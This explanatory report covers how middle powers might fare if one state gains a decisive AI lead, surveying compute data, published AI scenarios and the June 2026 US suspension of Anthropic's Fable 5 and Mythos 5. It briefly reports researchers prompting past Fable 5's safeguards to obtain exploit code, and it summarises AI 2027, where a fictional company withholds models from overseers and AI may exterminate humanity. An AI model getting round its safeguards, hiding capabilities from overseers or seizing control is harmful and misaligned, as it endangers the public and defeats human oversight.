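# The position of middle powers if one state gains a decisive AI advantage

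## What a decisive AI advantage is and which states are middle powers

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Other countries, including close American allies such as Japan and the United Kingdom, mostly rent those systems or download the ones that developers give away. If the United States or China pulled so far ahead that no other state could match or resist it, these countries might depend on the leader for a technology that their economies and armed forces could not do without. Some might keep their formal independence while the leader set or limited their main policies. The leader might also share part of its gains or access to its AI, which researchers call benefit-sharing. A country could experience more than one of these outcomes at once.

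Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, so a frontier model can fall behind within months. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might surpass people by as much as people surpass frogs or fieldmice. Experts disagree about how close AGI and superintelligence are, and a few think AGI has already arrived. *The AI Balance of Power*, by Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that many leaders of frontier companies think superintelligence could come within three to five years, while other researchers are more sceptical.

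### When a lead becomes decisive

A decisive AI advantage is a lead in AI large enough that its holder could impose its will on every other state, militarily or economically. The leading state is the one that holds such an advantage or is about to. A country can have the best models for years without a decisive advantage if it still can't coerce a determined rival. How big the lead must be depends partly on how long it lasts, because weapons and factories take time to build, and partly on how other states can respond.

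A decisive military advantage is a demanding standard. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that advanced AI could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. Either would remove the enemy's ability to strike back with nuclear weapons. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. No state has anything like this power in December 2026, and it is uncertain whether any ever will, so a decisive advantage is best treated as a possibility to plan for.

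The leading state may also lack full control of the AI behind its lead. Segal points out that private companies hold most of the ability to build frontier models. In late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anyone who speaks of an American advantage assumes that the US government can direct American companies, or at least rely on them.

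### Which states count as middle powers

Scholars of international relations have no agreed definition of a middle power. Their criteria include economic and military strength, regional influence, behaviour in international institutions and how a state's own diplomats describe it. Writers on AI tend to use the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this usage leaves out countries that matter for other reasons, such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the stricter rules for AI providers. It defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making still affects how companies deploy AI.

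A middle power can be defined as a state with economic, diplomatic or military weight that does not host a leading frontier AI developer. The United Kingdom, France and India qualify, and all three have nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan qualify on the size of their economies alone. So do South Korea, a major maker of memory chips, and Canada, a member of the G7 group of rich democracies. Taiwan also qualifies, although most governments do not recognise it as a state. Nearly every advanced AI chip is packaged there, meaning that its parts are joined into a working unit, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). That makes Taiwan's packaging a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that withholding it stops the rest.

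France, Canada and the UK are borderline cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues count neither country as a frontier host because, by outside estimates from July 2026, neither company had trained a model with the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that California's legal definition of a frontier model requires. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google owns it, and the British government cannot decide what happens to its models in the way the US government might.

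These states all start with other kinds of leverage, meaning things they can give or withhold that another state would make concessions to obtain or keep. Segal, whose list of middle powers includes the European Union and the Gulf states, says they hope to build an advantage in some part of the AI supply chain, such as chips, energy or talent, but he is unsure whether this hope is realistic. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is a little more optimistic. It argues that no middle power alone can match American or Chinese AI, but that together they can keep some real choice.

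### Who leads in December 2026, and by how much

The United States leads in AI, and several of its companies have similarly capable models. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. Google's best model scored 166 in October.

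Estimates of the AI gap between the United States and China range from a few months to most of a year. In October, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimates six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

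Measurements of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, give firmer numbers. The best of these models are Chinese. For each leading open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177.

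How far open models lag behind closed ones depends a good deal on the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity. The best open model in that comparison, the Chinese GLM-5.3, scored 160 in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that score between those of two OpenAI models released in March and April, while the leading closed models had reached 171. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private figure is probably the better guide to what a government would get by relying on open models.

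Countries differ far more in computing power, or compute, than in the quality of their AI models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries combined. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has a larger share of the number of chips, 18%, as 何 explains, but many of those chips are less powerful, partly because of American export controls.

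### Why a lead might compound

Building a better AI model takes programming, designing experiments and analyzing results, and AI systems now do a good deal of this work. A company with a better model can therefore build its next model sooner, and that model in turn speeds up work on the one after it. Rivals with weaker models go through the same cycle more slowly. Rendall and colleagues see the early stages of this cycle in the coding agents that AI engineers already rely on. If the cycle kept accelerating, it would lead to what researchers call an intelligence explosion. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

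Compute strengthens the effect, because a company with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much total compute as China. American companies divide that compute among themselves, so a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers, and Parrack guesses that if both labs had equally good models, the American lab's research would be about 1.9 times as fast.

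If the leader progresses 1.9 times as fast as its rival, a six-month lead would grow in one year to almost 17 months, measured at the rival's pace. This illustration assumes no leakage between the two sides, and the leakage may be large.

Revenue also helps the leader stay ahead. Customers pay extra for the best systems, a markup known as the frontier premium, when those systems are clearly more useful than cheap or open alternatives. The company that earns this premium can buy more chips and hire better people. Wang notes in Freedom Frequency that American labs attract many researchers from China with higher pay and more compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) put spending on computing clusters by the largest American technology companies at about $670 billion this year, while Brookings reports that Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI investors, plans to spend a little over $53 billion over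 three years.

Compute matters even when both sides have equally good AI. Parrack argues that the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces as the other side. In Segal's account, middle powers never catch up if frontier models keep needing enormous amounts of energy and capital and can speed up their own improvement.

### What might erode a lead

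The argument against a compounding lead is that AI capabilities spread from the leader to others. They spread most visibly through open-weight models, which anyone with suitable computers can use and the developer cannot take back. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, one such model, GLM-5.3, broke into six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. Cheap models of this quality could also reduce the extra amount customers pay for the most advanced models, leaving the leader with less revenue to buy its next round of chips.

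Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, which costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic says Chinese rivals are closing the gap quickly by doing this without permission. Anthropic was arguing for tighter export controls at the time and has a commercial interest in the claim. Even if the claim is right, distillation requires access to the stronger model's answers, so a leader could mostly prevent it by keeping its best model for internal use.

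Espionage would not have that limit. Parrack thinks the American lead is close to illusory if China can steal a model's parameters or the research secrets behind it, and he says frontier labs are not on track to secure themselves against a state. A thief would still need chips to run a stolen model, so espionage does more to close a gap in model quality than a gap in compute.

Hardware also spreads, because the leading companies share some suppliers and export controls have gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the difference as a sign of smuggling on that scale. That amount is still small compared with what American companies spend in a year.

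Finally, physical limits may slow the leader down. Even if an AI system can design a chip plant or a weapon in an afternoon, building it can still take years. The Carnegie Endowment calls the American compute lead fragile because of limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition. According to Epoch, the amount of AI compute added worldwide each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has since grown about 2.5-fold a year. Slower growth gives rivals time, unless the same limits slow them even more.

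### What evidence would separate the two

The evidence so far suggests that the American lead is eroding, or at least holding steady. A runaway lead should have made open models fall further behind, and they have not. In Raschka's data, which go back to May 2024, several flagship open models were about two to six months behind when released, with no steady trend. In cybersecurity the lag may even have shrunk. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it at four to seven months this summer, compared with six to ten in its earlier evaluations.

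This conclusion is tentative, partly because a lag in months can stay the same while the gap in ability grows. If frontier models began to gain in one month what used to take them four, a model three months behind would trail by a full year of progress at the old pace. The gap in scores matters as much as the gap in time, and a single measurement of either can mislead. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on November 4 and 93 days behind a month later, only because no better open model had appeared.

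Better early evidence would come from inside the companies. If AI were greatly speeding up its own development, new models should repeatedly score above the trend, and AI should be taking over whole research projects. Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the trend, but Bogaart and colleagues treat this as a single data point. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own research and publishing work, none reliably met its standards. The open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, which suggests they trail the closed models by more in useful work than some benchmarks indicate.

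All of these comparisons also leave out models that outsiders cannot use. Labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes. A growing delay between what a company uses internally and what it sells would be a warning sign for middle powers, because it would weaken both distillation and open-weight catch-up. Even a clearly widening gap would show only that a lead was compounding. Calling the lead decisive would require evidence that the leader could turn it into weapons or economic pressure that other states could not withstand.

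## How published AI scenarios depict allies and other states

No state has yet held a decisive AI advantage, so researchers often study what it would mean for other countries by writing scenarios. They choose assumptions, such as how fast AI improves and who controls it, and work out in detail what could follow. A scenario illustrates its assumptions but is not evidence of what will happen, however realistic the details. The best-known scenarios are mostly about the United States and China, and few describe what an ally would want or could do.

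### Carnegie's four worlds

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Carnegie Endowment researchers Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) sort possible futures by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the frontier premium, which is the best systems' edge over cheap ones. They call the four resulting worlds Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

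Chokepoint World, which combines fast progress with a large premium, comes closest to a decisive AI advantage. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy. The leading labs learn to block distillation and protect their research secrets, while the United States keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls. The gap between American and Chinese systems grows quickly. Washington then has the means and a motive to keep the best models from everyone else, as it briefly did in June 2026 with two of Anthropic's models. Allied governments might get privileged access, but the public would not. Outside the United States, the most likely winners are countries that supply something essential to the American AI industry, while countries that don't lose out.

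If the premium is small, a refusal to share the best models would do much less harm, because other countries could get nearly the same benefit from cheap ones. Each country's success would then depend on how well it used AI that everyone could obtain. The names Transform or Die and Adopt for Advantage suggest how much the speed of progress matters in this case. A country that adapts late could lose whole industries if progress is fast, but would have time to copy what works elsewhere if progress is slow. Slow progress with a large premium would still divide countries by access, but those with poor access would fall behind gradually and could look for substitutes.

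Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that fast progress and a large premium may well arrive together, because if extra compute is what makes progress fast, it also favours the country with the most compute. They consider chokepoints valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most. Their example of a successful bet is Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

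### Scenarios about Europe

European researchers have written some of the few scenarios that focus on a region other than the United States or China. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five futures that differ in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. They range from a technical plateau to a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI, with corporate dominance and geopolitical competition in between. Each has two endings.

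Europe does best in the Plateau scenario. Developers run short of good training data, American investment dries up and European companies build on open models. By the end of 2025, a company in one EU country has almost caught up with the leading American and Chinese developers. In the happier of the scenario's two endings, AI is cheap and available nearly everywhere by 2029. In the other, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful open model. Unrestricted versions spread online, and hackers use them to attack businesses and local governments. The EU responds by turning its cybersecurity agency into a supranational police force and, alongside the United States and China, banning the open release of the largest models. European governments have real influence in both endings because nobody controls the technology.

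That influence largely disappears in the Big AI scenario. Compute becomes the main source of progress, the United States controls the key parts of the chip supply chain, and a few American companies dominate. China lags, and Europe stalls because its governments disagree. In one ending, Silicon Blackmail, even governments cannot challenge these companies, so Washington might be unable to deliver the access it had negotiated with an ally. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the web edition of the study, warns that such concentration threatens the economic security and sovereignty of other states, particularly the EU.

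So far, events look more like the Big AI scenario than the Plateau scenario. The best models were still setting records in November 2026, and no European company had matched the leaders.

Daan Juijn also worked on a much darker story. Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues (2026), in *Europe 2031*, assume fast progress and a European response that is far too small. Their main events run as follows:

- In 2027, criminals use a powerful open model for a wave of ransomware attacks. The United States and China ban open frontier models, and Europe becomes more dependent on closed American ones.
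- In 2028, Washington forces the Netherlands to stop ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print chips, from exporting older equipment to China. Other EU members offer little support, and Europe gets nothing in return.
- In 2029, compute runs short and the United States rations frontier AI by country. Most of Europe falls into the second tier and loses half its allocation from American cloud companies. An EU vote to retaliate through trade fails to reach the required majority.
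- In 2030, the leading American AI company buys struggling European carmakers and converts their plants into robot factories.
- In 2031, the White House demands control of ASML. Europe must choose between becoming an American protectorate, siding with China and isolation.

In *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer 2026), the final demand is backed by a threat to cut Europe off from American computing power. In this scenario a chokepoint invites a takeover, while Carnegie presents it as protection. Both could be right. A supplier is safer if its customers would lose a great deal by trying to seize it, and if it has agreed terms with them before they become desperate. Schaefer's Europeans have no such agreement and don't act together when Washington first applies pressure.

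### Scenarios about the United States and China

Allies get even less in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most widely read scenario. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and builds superintelligence within about three years. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute, but it decides that the promise covers only models it releases to the public, so the British government doesn't know what the company has built.

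*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, AI wipes out humanity. In the other, the US government slows development, and a committee of company leaders and officials ends up in control of a superintelligence. By then, China has a weaker superintelligence of its own. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), the United States offers China resources in space in exchange for cooperation. China gets this offer because, unlike American allies, it has something dangerous to bargain with.

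RAND, an American research organisation with close ties to the US government, has approached the subject mainly from the American point of view. Its paper *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) presents four scenarios that differ in who controls AI: American companies, the US government, Chinese organisations or an international consortium. The scenario in which three Chinese organisations make a surprise breakthrough describes alarm among American political and military leaders, but does not mention Japan or South Korea, which are much closer to China.

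Pavel and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with eight scenarios in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. RAND's announcement, which geopolitic.ro (2025) reprinted, outlines three of them. In The New '90s, centralised development strengthens the United States and other countries trail. In Cold War 2, development is decentralised and US rivals gain, especially China. In The Corked Bottle, a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt work on AGI. Knowing whether the United States gains or loses is little help in predicting how its allies fare, since they could be rich partners or poor dependants in The New '90s.

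Other American studies include even fewer countries. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries. Each chooses between a normal and an accelerated programme, and one of them is certain to build AGI first. The winner receives a positive payoff, and so does the loser, for adopting AGI that the winner built. The model therefore assumes that the loser has access to the technology, although for a middle power that access is the main thing in doubt. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND crisis exercises in which participants advise a simulated US National Security Advisor.

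CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) also concentrates on the two superpowers. CNAS, a Washington think tank, considers four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is about to reach it, one alone has it, and both have it. Other countries appear mainly in its recommendations that the United States talk to its allies about AGI and offer other countries AI that is compatible with democracy and does not limit their choices unnecessarily. CNAS also argues that AGI would not bring dominance automatically, because its owner would still have to find uses for it that were valuable and worth the cost. The more dramatic scenarios, which move straight from having the best model to controlling other states, leave out this step.

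### Scenarios that give allies a role

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and influential proposal in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible, with superintelligence soon after, and expected the US government to end up running the project. A close coalition of democracies would take part, with Britain contributing Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea their role in the chip supply chain, and other NATO members their industry. He based the coalition partly on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. A wider group of countries would receive peaceful benefits in return for accepting rules. Two years after the series appeared, the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models, for both allies and rivals.

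In the American takeover scenario in RAND's 2023 study, the US government and selected partners, such as the United Kingdom, gain a monopoly over compute, algorithms and talent. Excluded governments start their own programmes for fear of being left behind, and the economies of those that can't keep up suffer. In RAND's consortium scenario, by contrast, many governments pay for joint research, and new bodies such as an Abu Dhabi AI Council help to set standards.

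In July 2026 AI Futures Project, which had earlier published *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, lists this spread of AI across several countries as one of the plan's four principles, intended to stop any one project from building an overwhelming lead.

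Middle powers benefit greatly from this deal, although they did not make it. The United States and China negotiate first, and Rodriguez and Cox explain that countries with major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain join later. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two superpowers agree, "and by extension the rest of the world". If the deal collapses, each superpower can destroy the compute the other has built since signing. Most middle powers would have no comparable way to enforce the deal.

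### Which assumptions decide the outcome

The following table compares nine of these futures.

| Scenario | Speed of progress | Who holds control | Role of other states | How they end up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World, Winter-Levy and colleagues | Fast | A few American companies, with US limits on access | Suppliers and customers | Split between those with access and those without |
| Plateau, Özcan and colleagues | Slows in 2026 | Nobody | Developers and regulators | Cheap AI, or widespread cyberattacks |
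| Big AI, Özcan and colleagues | Steady, driven by compute | A few American companies | Customers | Dependent |
| *Europe 2031*, Juijn and colleagues | Fast | The US and China, with a few companies | Suppliers | Protectorate, reliance on China or isolation |
| *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues | Very fast | A small American committee, or AI itself | Onlookers | Subject to the committee, or extinct |
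| The New '90s, Pavel and colleagues | Reaches AGI | The United States | Onlookers | Behind the United States |
| US takeover, Pavel and colleagues | Fast | The US government and selected partners | A few partners, many outsiders | Partners share control, some others decline |
| *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner | Very fast | A US-led project | Junior partners | Protected, with a share of the benefits |
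| *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project | Slowed by agreement | Many companies, under a US-China deal | Later signatories | Near the frontier and much richer |

In five of the nine scenarios, other states are only suppliers, customers or onlookers. In two more, some allies are partners of the United States. Companies outside the two superpowers come close to the AI frontier only in Plateau and *AI 2040*, where progress slows.

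Slower AI progress helps other states in these scenarios, but politics also matters. *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, which share several authors, both treat superintelligence as possible within a few years. Other countries fare far better in *AI 2040* because the superpowers agree to slow down and share what they learn. In the European scenarios, outcomes also depend on the frontier premium, because American rationing would be fairly harmless if open models were nearly as good as closed ones.

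How the leader uses AI may matter just as much. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a world in which AI mainly adds military power from one in which it mainly adds economic growth. A government can keep a military system to itself, but to profit from an economic lead it has to let businesses use the technology, ideally including businesses in allied countries. Allies are therefore more likely to get access in the second world, though they may not share equally in the gains. A post from the research group Forethought imagines the United States producing 99% of world output.

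### How much weight scenarios deserve

A detailed story can help find problems. Larsen (2026) argues in *Plan A* that a plan is more likely to hide difficulties or contradictions if nobody has worked through it step by step, and he would like to see rival plans tested this way. But each added event makes the whole story less likely. *Europe 2031* has five main steps after 2026. If each had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the full sequence would have about a 17% chance.

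Agreement among several scenarios is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a small group of people wrote many of them. Juijn worked on both European studies, Pavel and Ke on both sets of RAND scenarios, and Kokotajlo and three of his co-authors on both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. The scenarios' assumptions can also become outdated quickly. In 2023, Pavel and colleagues wrote that compute was widely available and that AI lacked the chokepoints that help governments control nuclear technology, but three years later Carnegie named one of its scenario worlds after AI's chokepoints.

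Governments may still act on such stories. The policy researcher Frederike Kaltheuner (2026), in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, observes that within weeks of the publication of *Europe 2031*, elite debate in Europe shifted from achieving sovereignty to getting access to frontier models, whatever Europe had to give up for it. She objects that most of the story's assumptions are hidden. It shows what happens if Europe ignores a real danger, but not what Europe would lose by preparing for one that never arrives. A middle power can guard against this by writing its own scenarios, centred on its own interests. Canada has started to do so, with its Privy Council Office co-hosting the workshop behind Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

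## Dependence on foreign AI and the June 2026 suspension of access

One state depends on another when it relies on something that the other can withdraw and that it cannot quickly replace. Ordinary trade seldom meets both conditions. A country that imports wheat can usually find another seller within weeks, and the first seller loses money by refusing to deliver. Dependence is weaker than subordination, in which the stronger state sets or limits the weaker one's policies. A dependent state may receive no demands for decades, but when one comes, refusing it is likely to harm the state.

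How much a country depends on foreign AI therefore varies with what it uses the AI for. A ministry that drafts letters with an American chatbot could switch to an open-weight model fairly easily. A power company that uses the best American model to find security flaws in its software has no equal substitute, because open models lag behind in cybersecurity.

### How control of a hub becomes power

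Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that large networks tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than the rest, and that money, goods and information have to pass through these hubs. By contrast, the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected global networks to make countries depend on one another, with several competing hubs and imbalances that shrink over time.

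A hub gives a state power over others if the state has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can give it orders. The state can then collect information about whoever uses the network, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. They compare two networks to show that a state can have one of these powers without the other. In financial messaging, the system through which banks arrange transfers, the United States and its allies could do both as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States didn't need its allies' agreement to make American companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for ordering them to cut off another country.

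Frontier AI is similarly concentrated, with a few American companies supplying most of the world's best models. Until June 2026, it was unclear whether the US government could order those companies to cut off foreigners' access, or how quickly it could do so.

### From limited release to shutdown

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than most human specialists. The company kept it from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing, a programme to repair important software before attackers have similar tools. Those organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Few of the early users were outside the United States, although Britain's AI Security Institute was among the first to test the model. In May, 30 members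 of the European Parliament called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a press report that the countries included Japan, South Korea, India, Canada, France and Germany. ENISA was due to become the first EU agency to join. On the same day the White House published an executive order inviting companies to show the government their most capable models before any other partner saw them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that the threshold determining which models the order covers is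 classified, so outsiders cannot check it.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models for all customers. It announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

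The letter cited national security but gave no details. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, an open Chinese model. Despite this result, in which it had an obvious interest, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

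Officials also worried more broadly that military intelligence services in China or Russia might use such models, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

The suspension left some American users unaffected and took less from some foreign users than headlines implied. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept the older Mythos Preview. Constantin describes ENISA as cut off, but the agency had not yet started using the model. In early June it had an offer but no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The order stopped Anthropic from keeping a promise to an ally, which may worry other governments as much as losing a working service would have.

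### How access returned

Accounts of the restoration differ on dates, partly because the two models came back separately. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported that evening in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* dates this step to 30 June, but Anthropic also gives 26 June. On 30 June the government lifted the export controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The title of Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, slightly understates the interruption, since customers were without Fable 5 for 19 days.

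| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with foreign partners waiting |
| From September | The public, worldwide | ENISA as well |

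OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. On 26 June it said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Only a small group of vetted partners could use the model at first, and OpenAI shared their details with the authorities.

Allies still did not have equal access after the export controls ended. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, more than three months after Anthropic offered access. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that the agency did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and Britain's institute reportedly did not either. Washington caused only part of the delay, because Anthropic and the European Commission had spent months negotiating terms.

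In Farrell and Newman's terms, the US government had found a chokepoint. Export-control law gave it a power over AI models that it had lacked over the internet, and it used that power in an afternoon, without consulting allies. The panopticon effect is also possible. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can catch misuse, and a government that could demand those records would learn a lot about foreign companies and ministries.

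### How allies responded

France's official advisory council on digital policy, the French AI and Digital Council, responded within three days with *Dependence Day?* (2026), which called the shutdown the arrival of the "kill switch", a threat that Europeans had often discussed. It listed two earlier, smaller cases. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court has been without access to American digital services since the United States sanctioned him in 2025. More than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts soon signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

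Governments did much less collectively. G7 leaders met that same month in Évian-les-Bains, France, and had lunch with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The executives asked for a US-led coalition to set binding safety rules and agree on access to advanced models. According to RUSI, the leaders did not discuss the directive, and the meeting produced nothing conclusive. NATO held its summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after Fable 5 returned. European allies were frustrated about access, but Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, wrote beforehand that the official programme would barely mention the issue.

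Observers disagree about whether Washington was targeting foreigners in general. The French council thought so, and saw the order as an extension of American efforts to contain China. Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that officials had a domestic cybersecurity concern, chose export controls because no other tool would work as quickly, and harmed allies only incidentally. Leicht's explanation fits the events better, since the order also cut off Americans and came with no demand on any other government. It offers allies little reassurance, because a state that withholds access to extract a concession will usually restore it once it gets one. In June, allies had no demand to meet and could only wait while Anthropic and the US government settled the matter.

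### Whether selective access will become normal

A month before the directive, Leicht's *Cut Off* predicted that access to the best models would soon be scarce and selective. It gave security as one reason. Developers hold back models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons until defenders have had time to prepare, and they have reason to restrict customers who might distill their models.

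Scarce compute adds to the problem, because every answer from a frontier model uses chips that could have served someone else, whereas most software can be supplied to one more customer at almost no cost. Efficiency gains will make today's best model cheap next year, but by then there will be a better one. Leicht expects American companies to get priority if capacity runs short, either because the US government insists or because they can pay more. He also expects officials who control access for security reasons to start using that control as leverage in other disputes, such as trade negotiations.

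As a result, a new model would go first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, most of them American, and then to companies that pass strict checks. Everyone else would get it months later, often only inside a limited product such as a chatbot. By the time they could use it freely, the groups ahead of them would already be getting the next model.

Fable 5's return after 19 days is evidence against a harsh version of this forecast, since Washington could have kept the restriction. But Leicht predicted delay rather than permanent exclusion, and access to Mythos 5 closely followed the queue he predicted. Access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did not follow it, as ENISA had the model within about a week of its release on 3 September, even though OpenAI had warned about its cyber capabilities. A wait as long as ENISA's for Mythos 5 would also harm allies more if AI progress sped up.

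AI companies have a strong commercial reason to lobby for foreign access to their models, which may help explain why the June restriction was so short. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay cuts into that revenue. He adds that investors are paying for huge data centres because they expect American AI to have a worldwide market. The incentive weakens if compute is scarce, because a company that can sell all its capacity at home loses little by turning foreign customers away.

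Competition also helps when a single company refuses access. While Anthropic was still holding back Mythos in the spring, OpenAI offered its own new model to the European Commission, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Competition helps much less when the US government refuses access, since both companies must obey American law and both limited their models in June.

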